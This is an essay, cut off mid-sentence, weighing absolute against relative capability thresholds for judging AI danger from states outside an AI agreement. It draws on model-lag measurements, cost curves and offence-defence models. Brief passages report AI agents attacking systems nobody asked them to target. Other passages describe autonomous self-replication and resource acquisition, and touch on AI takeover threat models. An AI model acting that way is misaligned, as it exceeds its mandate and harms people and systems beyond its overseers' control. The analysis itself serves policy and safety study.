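# Absolute and relative capability thresholds for judging AI risk from countries outside an agreement

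## Two ways to judge when a country outside an AI agreement becomes dangerous

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would commit its members to limits on the systems they build or let companies build. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft in which the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a similar cap with the NATO countries and China as signatories. Both proposals account for countries that don't join.

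The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a "party" as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a "third State", and a treaty cannot impose duties on it without its consent. A non-party to an AI agreement is a state that has not joined it, together with the developers and users on its territory. The definition includes developers because companies build AI systems more often than ministries do.

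Members of an agreement must therefore decide when a non-party's AI has become a danger to them. Scher and colleagues foresee measures against outsiders that escalate from export controls on AI chips to sanctions, and possibly to disrupting another state's AI project. Members would punish a country for harmless software if they acted too early, and would fail to prevent the harm if they acted too late.

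AI from a country outside the agreement can affect members in several ways. The country's government may use it. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his main worry was an authoritarian government building models more powerful than American ones and using them for permanent military superiority or deep repression at home. Private groups in the country may also use it, with or without the government's knowledge.

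Danger can also arise when a laboratory in a non-party releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. After release, the developer cannot watch what users do with the model or take it back. The capability is then available everywhere, including inside the member states, so the non-party's own intentions matter much less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of research needs, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, the most capable AI systems at a given time.

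AI can cause harm by accident, even when nobody has hostile intent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This happened in the leading AI industry, at a company with a safety staff. A laboratory under no agreement and with fewer precautions could have the same accident with a weaker model.

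### A follower six months behind

Suppose the best AI systems in a country outside the agreement always trail the frontier by six months, and the frontier rises by one point a month on a scale of capability. A system at 100 points can coach someone with no laboratory training through making a known and deadly virus. If the leaders' systems reach 100 on 1 January, the outside country's systems reach it on 1 July, when the leaders' are at 106.

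An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability that counts as dangerous whatever anyone else has. If members set it at 100, the non-party becomes dangerous on 1 July and stays dangerous. A relative threshold is set by distance from the frontier, so it moves as the frontier moves. Suppose members decide that danger begins within two points of the leaders. On 1 July the threshold is 104 and the non-party is at 100. A year later the threshold is 116 and the non-party is at 112. As long as the gap stays the same, the non-party never crosses the threshold, even though within a year its systems are far past the point at which they can teach a novice to make the virus.

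In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner drew much the same distinction, between policies with "fixed-capability targets" and those with "frontier targets". She argued that chip export controls may realistically limit how many countries can train a frontier system, but cannot stop people from eventually reaching a given level of capability with a few processors in a basement.

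The natural place for a relative threshold is parity, which means having systems about as capable as the leaders', or somewhat short of it. A country's distance from parity can be measured as a lag or as a capability gap. The lag is the time between a leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it, here six months. The capability gap is the difference in capability at one moment, here six points. When the leaders' rate of progress changes, the gap can change even if the lag doesn't. If the leaders start gaining two points a month and the non-party still follows six months later, the gap widens to twelve points.

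The opposite case matters more for agreements. Suppose that on 1 July the members agree to stop at 106, while the non-party keeps gaining a point a month. Without speeding up, it comes within two points of them on 1 November and draws level on 1 January. Under a relative threshold, then, an agreement that holds its members back can itself turn a harmless outsider into a dangerous one. A real follower might slow down once it had no leader to copy. Finke plans for a related case, in which a state that was well behind buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and so ends up on "roughly equal footing" with the leading signatories. He proposes a withdrawal clause with a notice period short enough for the signatories to stay ahead.

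### The case for a fixed level

One of two common candidates for an absolute threshold is the ability to help with weapons. Researchers measure this help as uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person or group gains from using an AI system. A model that explains how to grow a virus may give a novice a great deal of uplift but an experienced virologist very little, so a biology exam score is not enough to judge how dangerous a model is. Toner notes that leading companies have begun trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons.

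The other candidate is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing resources, copies itself to them and keeps itself running without human help. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, each use their own term for a similar ability. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the key abilities in these accounts are acquiring resources, getting a copy out of the developer's machines, adapting to new surroundings and self-improvement.

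The argument for a fixed capability threshold is that a weapon does the same harm to its victims even if another country has a better AI system. Someone who has learned from a model how to make smallpox is no less dangerous after another country releases a stronger model. Even if nearly all users are harmless, one attack may be enough to do great harm. Scher and colleagues expect AI to bring some technologies that are cheap to use for attack and infeasible to defend against, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even in areas where defenders may eventually win, such as computer security, attackers could have the capability before defenders are ready. They also write that a single artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange if any non-signatory built it.

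A fixed threshold makes sense only if defence cannot cancel the harm. Scher and colleagues argue for this premise openly, but many people who quote a fixed threshold leave it unsaid. If everyone in the member states had already received an effective vaccine against the virus in the example, a model at 100 points would add almost nothing to the danger they face. A fixed level of capability is therefore dangerous relative to the defences of a certain date. Members who adopt one need a way to raise it when defences improve, or a reason to think that defences against this harm will never improve enough.

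### The case for distance from the frontier

The rival argument starts from the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The leaders' systems could do six months ago whatever a non-party's systems can do today, and they can now do it better. Suppose the non-party's model can find a flaw in the software that runs a power grid. The leaders' model could have found the same flaw six months earlier, and the grid's operator could have fixed it since then.

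In the version of the argument that Toner has heard from others, people could use GPT-6 to defend against hacking at the level of GPT-5, or use one Claude model's biomedical knowledge to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with its predecessor. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, likewise think the developers with the most computing power may be able to build defensive tools against weaker models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems "pointed in the right direction" to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

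A fixed capability threshold also becomes less useful in practice over time. Reaching any given capability gets cheaper, so every country with a technology industry will eventually cross the threshold, followed by small companies and then hobbyists. Once everyone has crossed it, the threshold no longer helps members decide whom to worry about, and sanctioning everyone would be unworkable.

A relative threshold assumes that someone turns the lead into defence and that the defence reaches the people at risk. For example, a laboratory with the stronger model has to use it to look for flaws in the right software, an engineer has to write the repair, and a hospital that has not updated its computers in ten years has to install it. Some members of the agreement may have no frontier systems of their own and no right to use anyone else's. Even a six-year lead does nothing for them if those who hold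 it use it for other things. Toner grants that using stronger models against weaker ones "can work to some extent in some cases", but she treats it as one part of a much wider defensive effort. Heim and Pilz make an exception for fields such as biotechnology, where the attacker's advantage may be so large that even superior models are not much use to the defender.

Both camps can agree that the months between 1 January and 1 July are preparation time, when defenders have a capability, or know of it, before less careful actors have it. Those who favour an absolute threshold see 1 July as a deadline, after which the members are exposed to whatever they have failed to fix. Those who favour a relative threshold expect another six months to prepare for each new danger, and think defenders who use that time well need never fall behind. They are right only if six months is long enough for the defence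 in question.

One kind of relative threshold does not need the premise about defence. Where states compete for power, the gap between them can itself be the danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes this point about rivalry between the United States and China. It argues that no discrete level of superintelligence gives supremacy to the state that reaches it a week early, and that "the gap in capabilities is what counts". One person can consistently hold relative and absolute views for different harms. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will have more powerful models than America, which is a concern about who is ahead. His secondary concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and to address it he proposes testing every sufficiently capable model,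 whatever country it comes from.

### Capability, distance and protection

Part of the dispute comes from treating three questions of fact as one: what the outsider's AI can do, how far behind the frontier it is, and how well protected its possible targets are. The answers vary independently. A country level with the leaders in 2023 could have done little harm with its AI because, as Amodei recalls, the models of that time were not capable of significant cyberattacks. If the non-party in the example slipped from six months behind the frontier to two years behind, it would still reach 100 points, but eighteen months later.

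People most often leave out the question about protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) models risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and treats capability as one part of threat, alongside intent and control. On that model, a report that a non-party's system has passed some test describes only part of the threat. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three kinds of response once a capability has spread: making dangerous uses harder, blocking or softening the initial harm, and limiting the damage that follows. For the virus in the example, these might mean screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling masks, and keeping spare hospital beds.

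None of those three measures requires a frontier AI system, so a country with no AI industry could be well protected, while a country with a two-year lead could have empty warehouses. Neither threshold measures protection directly. Using an absolute threshold means assuming that protection is absent or fixed, and using a relative threshold means inferring it from the size of the lead. Either assumption can be badly wrong for a particular country and harm.

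How wrong either threshold would be depends on the harm. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one domain and defenders in another, and that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defence. Developers can send a software fix over the internet to every machine that will accept it. In Amodei's estimate for Anthropic, building a defence against an engineered pandemic would take several years even in the best case. An AI system that replicates without permission may have no government behind it for members to threaten or bargain with. Between rival armies, a small difference in capability might decide a war. So members may need an absolute threshold for one of these harms and a relative threshold for another,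 and they can find out which only by examining hacking, biological weapons, uncontrolled AI and state power separately.

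## How efficiency gains bring a fixed capability to followers while leaders move ahead

A country that trails the frontier can still reach a given capability later, because the cost of training an AI system to that level keeps falling. In 2017, training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) concluded in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such efficiency gains let followers reach the capabilities leaders have now, but usually also let leaders reach more advanced ones.

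### One curve and two effects

Pilz and colleagues model how a developer's spending on computing power, or compute, translates into AI performance. The price of hardware determines how many calculations, b, a developer can buy with a sum of money, i, so b = f_h(i). The quality of the training method determines the performance, p, that a model reaches after that many calculations, so p = f_a(b). Combining the two formulas gives performance as a function of spending, p = f_a(f_h(i)), which they shorten to p = f_c(i) and call compute efficiency. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the same spending produces higher performance.

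Efficiency gains lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. This is the access effect. The same gains also raise the performance that each developer can get from a fixed budget, including the developer with the most money. This is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift in the relationship between spending and performance, so an improvement that helps a follower normally helps the leader as well.

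Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot afford. The large investor always arrives first because, at any given time, a given amount of spending buys the same capability for everyone, so the largest budget buys the most.

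The large investor may not know that its model has capability X, which may be dangerous. In this framework, "performance" means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word, while "capability" means what the AI can do as a result, such as write working code. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous ones may be discovered only after the public has the model. They also allow for exceptions to the rule that the largest investors reach a capability first. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A specialised biological tool could therefore appear first in a laboratory with modest resources.

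### Where the assumptions give way

In the simple version of their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that improvements reach everyone equally, and that nobody can use an AI model they did not train. They then relax all three assumptions.

Leaders have raised their spending steeply. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If a leader multiplies its budget by twenty while a follower's stays the same, both benefit from efficiency gains, but the leader also gains capability from the extra spending, so the follower falls further behind.

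Leaders also now keep more of their improvements to themselves. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips. New methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, something leaks, or someone else has the same idea. Pilz and colleagues add that if AI systems become good enough to do research on chips and algorithms, the leaders will be able to run more and better automated researchers than anyone else.

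By contrast, the assumption that nobody can use another developer's model makes followers look further behind than they are. For many countries outside the agreement, this assumption may matter more than the other two.

The model also applies only if extra performance remains valuable. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more spending can't improve their accuracy much. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers catch up. This is a problem for a relative threshold, because if a follower's model already gives a complete and correct answer to a dangerous question, a leader's stronger model can't give a better one. The leader's extra ability then protects people only if it is useful for something else, such as building a defence.

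### Whether cheap models converge on the best

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, argues that the whole field will reach something like a ceiling. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI* (2026), the paper compares two developers that both start by spending $1,000 on a model. One keeps spending $1,000 on each model, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year, reaching about $600,000 after five years and $366 million after ten. Both get the same cheaper chips and better methods. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but its advantage later shrinks.

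The result depends on measuring performance by loss, a penalty a model incurs when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next in a text. More compute lowers the loss, but only towards a floor, because no model can predict human writing perfectly.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) halves a model's distance from the floor. The poor developer's model is 1 unit above the floor. The rich developer has a hundred times the compute, so its model is 0.25 units above the floor and its lead is 0.75 units. If efficiency then improves a hundredfold, the poor developer's model will also be 0.25 units above the floor. The rich developer's lead can then be no more than 0.25 units, however much it spends, because its model cannot go below the floor.

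The main question is whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what two models can do. If a dangerous capability appears abruptly at a certain loss, a leader could have it while a follower with only slightly higher loss does not. Gundlach and his colleagues are unsure whether their model holds when AI systems train on synthetic data or on data chosen as they learn, since such systems could acquire skills that go beyond imitating people. They also say that small differences can have large effects in contests between adversaries. Hacking is such a contest, so loss alone is a poor guide to whether a lead in hacking still matters.

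Their evidence from actual models is thin. Scores converge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but scores on any exam with a maximum mark eventually will. They also found rapid convergence among commercial models with fixed budgets for running them, though the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls these data suggestive and sparse.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months and 7 points behind the frontier. For the first five months of 2026, it found that the gap had not shrunk, averaging four months and 8 points. This is a weak test of the MIT argument, because the companies behind these models have far more than $1,000 to spend and raise their budgets too.

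Both arguments imply that a follower eventually crosses any absolute threshold that the leaders have crossed, but they differ on whether it ever comes close to the leaders. Pilz and colleagues' argument implies that a non-party with a modest budget may never do so, while the MIT researchers' argument implies that nearly everyone eventually will. If the MIT researchers are right, a relative threshold would end up identifying almost every country as dangerous, and the leaders would have little advantage left to use for defence.

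### Putting numbers on the two effects

Suppose that reaching some capability costs $100 million today and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, and $1 million after about 4.2 years. A small company could then afford a capability that once required a large company's budget, in less time than many governments need to negotiate a treaty.

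The threefold rate is only an illustration, but past cases come close to it. The drop from $1,000 to $5 for the ImageNet program averaged about 3.8-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also cite the company Mosaic, which in 2022 reported matching GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, or about 3.2-fold a year. The MIT researchers rely on a 2024 estimate that progress in algorithms doubles effective compute every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. If chips also double in performance per dollar every two years, the combined rate is about fourfold a year, and the cost of the $100 million capability falls to $1 million after 3.3 years.

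If efficiency triples every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after about 2.1 years, and one with a hundredth reaches it after about 4.2 years.

Epoch AI's general index provides a second illustration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. Suppose that the frontier gains 14 points a year, that some danger begins at 180, and that a non-party follows six months behind. The leaders then reach 180 in about 5 months and the non-party in about 11, while the capability gap between them stays at 7 points.

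Now suppose that the leaders gain 28 points a year and the lag is still six months. The gap widens to 14 points, so by a relative threshold the non-party looks twice as far from being dangerous, and members who watched only the gap would feel safer. But the leaders now reach 180 in about 2.6 months and the non-party in about 8.6, roughly two and a half months sooner than before.

If progress is slower, at 7 points a year, the non-party needs about 16 months to reach 180, which gives defenders five more months, but the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. No speed is better by both thresholds, so members deciding how fast their own companies should go have to know which threshold matters for the harm they fear most.

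### How far behind followers are

Anyone measuring a lag has to choose a test, a follower and two dates. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined one of the same models across several subjects (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). At Epoch AI, Barry used an index built from hacking tests alone (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and Mantell and Stewart gave the individual scores (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

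| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects tested | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
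| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |

Overall, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its 70 short tasks include finding and exploiting software flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking codes. Eighteen suit a technical person with little hacking experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

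The simulated attacks take much longer. In one, a model must complete 32 steps to break through a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and none has active defenders. A stall could also mean either that the model lacked the hacking skill for one step or that it could not sustain a long task. AISI also did not tune the open-weight models for their best performance, so it probably underestimates them a little.

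Another method rates hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals. A study using this method found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind, according to the website 4o4 AI's account of Jack Clark's summary in the newsletter Import AI. Four different methods therefore give a lag in hacking of between four and seven months.

Part of the remaining spread comes from the end date each estimate uses. AISI and CAISI measure from the leader's release to the follower's release, while Barry's figure and Raschka's main figures run to the date of writing. By the second method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops.

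The lag also depends on which follower is measured. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has a lag of 177 days. Users in a country outside the agreement can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, so its shorter lag is the one that applies to them.

Some tests also make followers seem closer to leaders than they are. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 a score of 91. Both were close to the maximum, so the test could hardly separate them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Opus 4.8 scored 38. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly below Opus 4.6 on its own private software test. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes unintentionally,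 but not towards one they have never seen.

Every figure in the table also describes past progress. The 93 days are the time since a leader first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's current score. Members cannot infer from them how long an open-weight model will take to match Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 31 points higher on the same index. AISI likewise warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, but the leading score had risen to 171. They caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

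Raschka notes that companies may have reached the leading scores earlier with models they had not released. If so, followers are further behind the frontier than any of these measurements show. Leaders may then have had more time to prepare than the public record suggests, provided they used their private models for defence.

### Getting a capability without training it

These lags are far shorter than the roughly two years that the cost calculation gave for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 66 septillion calculations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Moonshot used about 5.8 septillion, roughly an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

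If better algorithms save 2.8-fold a year, an elevenfold saving should take more than two years, but this one took less than six months. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and methods may now be improving faster than estimated in 2024. Followers can also benefit from what leaders have already built.

The simplest way for a non-party to get the capability is to pay for access to a leader's model over the internet. The leader's company can monitor what customers do, refuse requests and close accounts, so a non-party that depends on this access can lose it suddenly.

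Downloading an open-weight model gives a non-party much firmer possession of it. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI's staff downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on servers they controlled, without using Z.ai's service. Officials or private groups in a non-party could do the same. They would need enough chips to run the model, but they would not need anyone who knows how to train one. They could also remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

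Running costs can also be low. For tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task of $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. An attacker with a limited budget might therefore do more with DeepSeek, the weaker model, because the same money buys over forty times as many attempts.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This spares it much of the experimentation the leader had to do. A distilled model can also look remarkably efficient because its training compute excludes the compute the leader used to develop the stronger model. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, which the leader can restrict. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to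 nine months behind their competitors, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Theft is the fastest way for a follower to catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect that rival companies, states or major terrorist groups may try to break into a leading developer and copy its model's parameters. A successful thief would close any gap in a day, and might even get a model that the developer had not yet released. But the thief could fall behind again. If the frontier gained 14 points a year and the thief could not train models itself, it would be 7 points behind after six months.

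A follower can copy only from someone ahead of it. If the members of an agreement stopped at some level, a non-party could still use the methods above to reach that level, but it would need its own research or another non-party's to go further. The lags in the table come from a period when leaders kept advancing and followers could learn from them, so they are a poor basis for predicting how quickly a non-party would overtake leaders who had halted.

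### What open-weight lags show about a state

The lag between the best open-weight model and the frontier determines the minimum capability that every non-party can obtain. Even a country with no AI companies can use models that match the frontier of a few months ago, as long as it can get or rent chips. This lag is usually the figure that matters for an absolute threshold, because once an open-weight model has crossed the threshold, members gain little by asking which countries could have built it.

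These lags are a much weaker guide to what a government can build. Epoch AI has also compared countries directly, counting both open and closed models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months. That average covers several years of a changing race, and a country's best public model may not be its best model. Companies' public releases in spring 2026 gave no sign of a large hidden lead. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149, slightly below the 152 of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later. However, a government laboratory could still have a stronger system that it has kept secret, which public test scores would not reveal.

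A state may also have much less ability than the models on its territory suggest. Suppose officials in a small country outside the agreement run Kimi K3.1 Pro but have no one who can train a comparable system. If Moonshot and its rivals stopped publishing weights, that country would have only the models it had already downloaded, while China could keep developing better ones. Members of the agreement would therefore have no reason to treat the two national programmes as equals just because both countries use the same model.

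The number of chips also limits what a state can do with a model. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A country with far less computing power could run only a small number of copies of a strong model. A few copies are enough to advise one person on making a virus, but searching a whole country's software for flaws or automating a large research programme takes thousands of copies working for a long time. A non-party that downloaded a strong model could therefore cross an absolute threshold for biological weapons while remaining far from parity in military or economic power.

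## How leaders can turn a head start into protection

A six-month lag gives the leaders six months to prepare for an attack, but does not stop one. Suppose their newest model can find serious flaws in the software that controls water pumps, and an open-weight model with the same ability will come out half a year later. To protect a town's water, the leading company has to recognise that its model has this ability and produce a repair, and the town has to install the repair on its pumps before the open-weight model comes out.

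The argument that leaders' defences outpace what followers can build depends on a series of such steps and fails if any of them fails.

### Where the chain can break

If members halt their progress and a non-party overtakes them, members no longer reach new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the gap narrows because leaders put safety ahead of capability.

Leaders also have to notice what their models can do, and the later they notice, the less time they have to prepare. They may have no time at all. Toner worries that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already available to the public much better at hacking, in which case attackers could have the new ability as soon as the leaders do.

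Knowing how an attack works doesn't always help anyone build a countermeasure. A model that finds a flaw in pump software can often help write the repair. But Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. They also note that leaders would struggle to use advanced models for defence if they could not control them.

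Deployment is often the slowest step, and a better model may do little to speed it up. According to Pilz and colleagues, a defensive AI system might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human, which creates new risks. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might require monitoring their private messages. Companies may not build such defences unless governments pay for them.

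### Counting the months

The time for which people are exposed is the time needed to find the problem, fix it and deploy the fix, minus the lag:

exposure = find + fix + deploy − lag

If the result is negative, the defence is ready early and the exposure is zero.

Suppose a bank needs five months: one to find the flaws in its software, one to write repairs and three to install them. A hospital with older machines needs twelve months, because installation takes ten. With a lag of six months, the bank finishes a month early and the hospital is exposed for six months. If the lag falls to four months, the bank is exposed for one month and the hospital for eight. AISI measured lags of four to seven months for hacking, a range that includes both cases, so a small measurement error could decide whether the bank looks safe.

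The lag in this formula runs from the day the defenders start work. If the leading company takes two months to recognise what its model can do, a six-month head start gives defenders only four months.

Now suppose a much better model cuts the time for finding and fixing flaws to almost nothing. The hospital still needs ten months to install the repairs, so if the non-party is six months behind, the hospital is exposed for four months. The capability gap between the leaders and the non-party could double without making the hospital any safer. This is a serious weakness in a relative threshold based on the capability gap alone.

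A steady lag doesn't guarantee steady protection either. If a new dangerous hacking ability appears at the frontier every three months, the bank can deal with each one in time. The hospital is exposed to each one for six months, so it is soon exposed to two at all times. A relative threshold therefore works for the bank but not for the hospital, although both face the same non-party.

The formula assumes that an attacker strikes as soon as it has the capability. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop this assumption in a model of conflict between AI systems. They wanted to know whether the future is likely to hold one dominant superintelligence or several, which they call the polarity problem. Their answer depends on the time needed to prepare an attack, the time needed to prepare a defence, and the lag between the first system and the second. If the system that is behind attacks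 and the leader defends, the attack succeeds only if

lag + attack time < defence time

If an attacker needs two months to prepare, the hospital is exposed for four months instead of six. If the attacker needs seven months, the attack comes too late. Members can therefore gain as much by delaying attackers a month, for instance by making dangerous materials harder to buy, as by lengthening the lag by a month.

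Nobody knows these times exactly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest modeling each with a bell-shaped distribution. If the lag averages six months and the bank's work averages five, each with a standard deviation of two months, the bank is early on average but late about 36% of the time, ignoring attack time. If it faces five unrelated dangers of this kind, it has about an 89% chance of being late at least once.

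The model also simplifies by assuming that a finished defence stops every later attack and that each side gets only one move. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that computer security shaped their thinking, and that a struggle between AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war. Their inequality therefore suits a software patch better than a vaccine that protects only some of the people who take it.

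In the basic version of the model, the leader attacks, and wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the follower's defence time. A long lag therefore helps the leader attack as well as defend, so a non-party may see members' lead as a threat and hurry its own AI programme. The online essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* makes a similar point about defensive technology, citing anti-ballistic missiles as a defence that can be very destabilising.

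### Adaptation buffers as an alternative to nonproliferation

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time to prepare between when frontier models gain a capability and when widely available models have it. She proposes using these buffers fully instead of trying to prevent access to dangerous models indefinitely. Preventing access would require tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models, and she expects this approach to become more invasive and less effective each year as capabilities get cheaper.

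She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly credits a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, for whatever success nuclear controls have had. Even with that advantage, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

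Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new frontier models private. The other is to forecast a dangerous capability so that defenders can start work early. The hospital needs six more months than the lag provides. It could get three from a later open-weight release and three from an earlier warning, and its exposure would fall to zero even though the capability would still spread.

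Much of the work Toner has in mind doesn't require a frontier model. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems about the attacks they are likely to face, and plan how the economy would recover from a major one. They could also build factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity.

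Her approach uses both kinds of threshold. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, determines what defenders must prepare for, and the distance from the frontier determines how long they have. Members could likewise choose an absolute threshold for each harm and treat the lag as the time available to prepare.

Toner doesn't promise that the time will be enough, and she would doubt it if several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also excludes from her argument the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but they have never lived with machines smarter than people.

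### Whether an attacker needs only one opening

A defender has to guard every way in because an attacker needs only one. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, apply this objection to AI systems that try to seize power. They favour several layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another misses. But if an attacker can win in one domain, and that is enough for a takeover, successful defence in every other domain won't prevent it. They call this the "single domain theorem". For example, a country could secure all its computers and still lose to an engineered virus.

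Whether one opening remains depends partly on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a search for software flaws. The attacker wants zero days, which are flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and neither search affects the other, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

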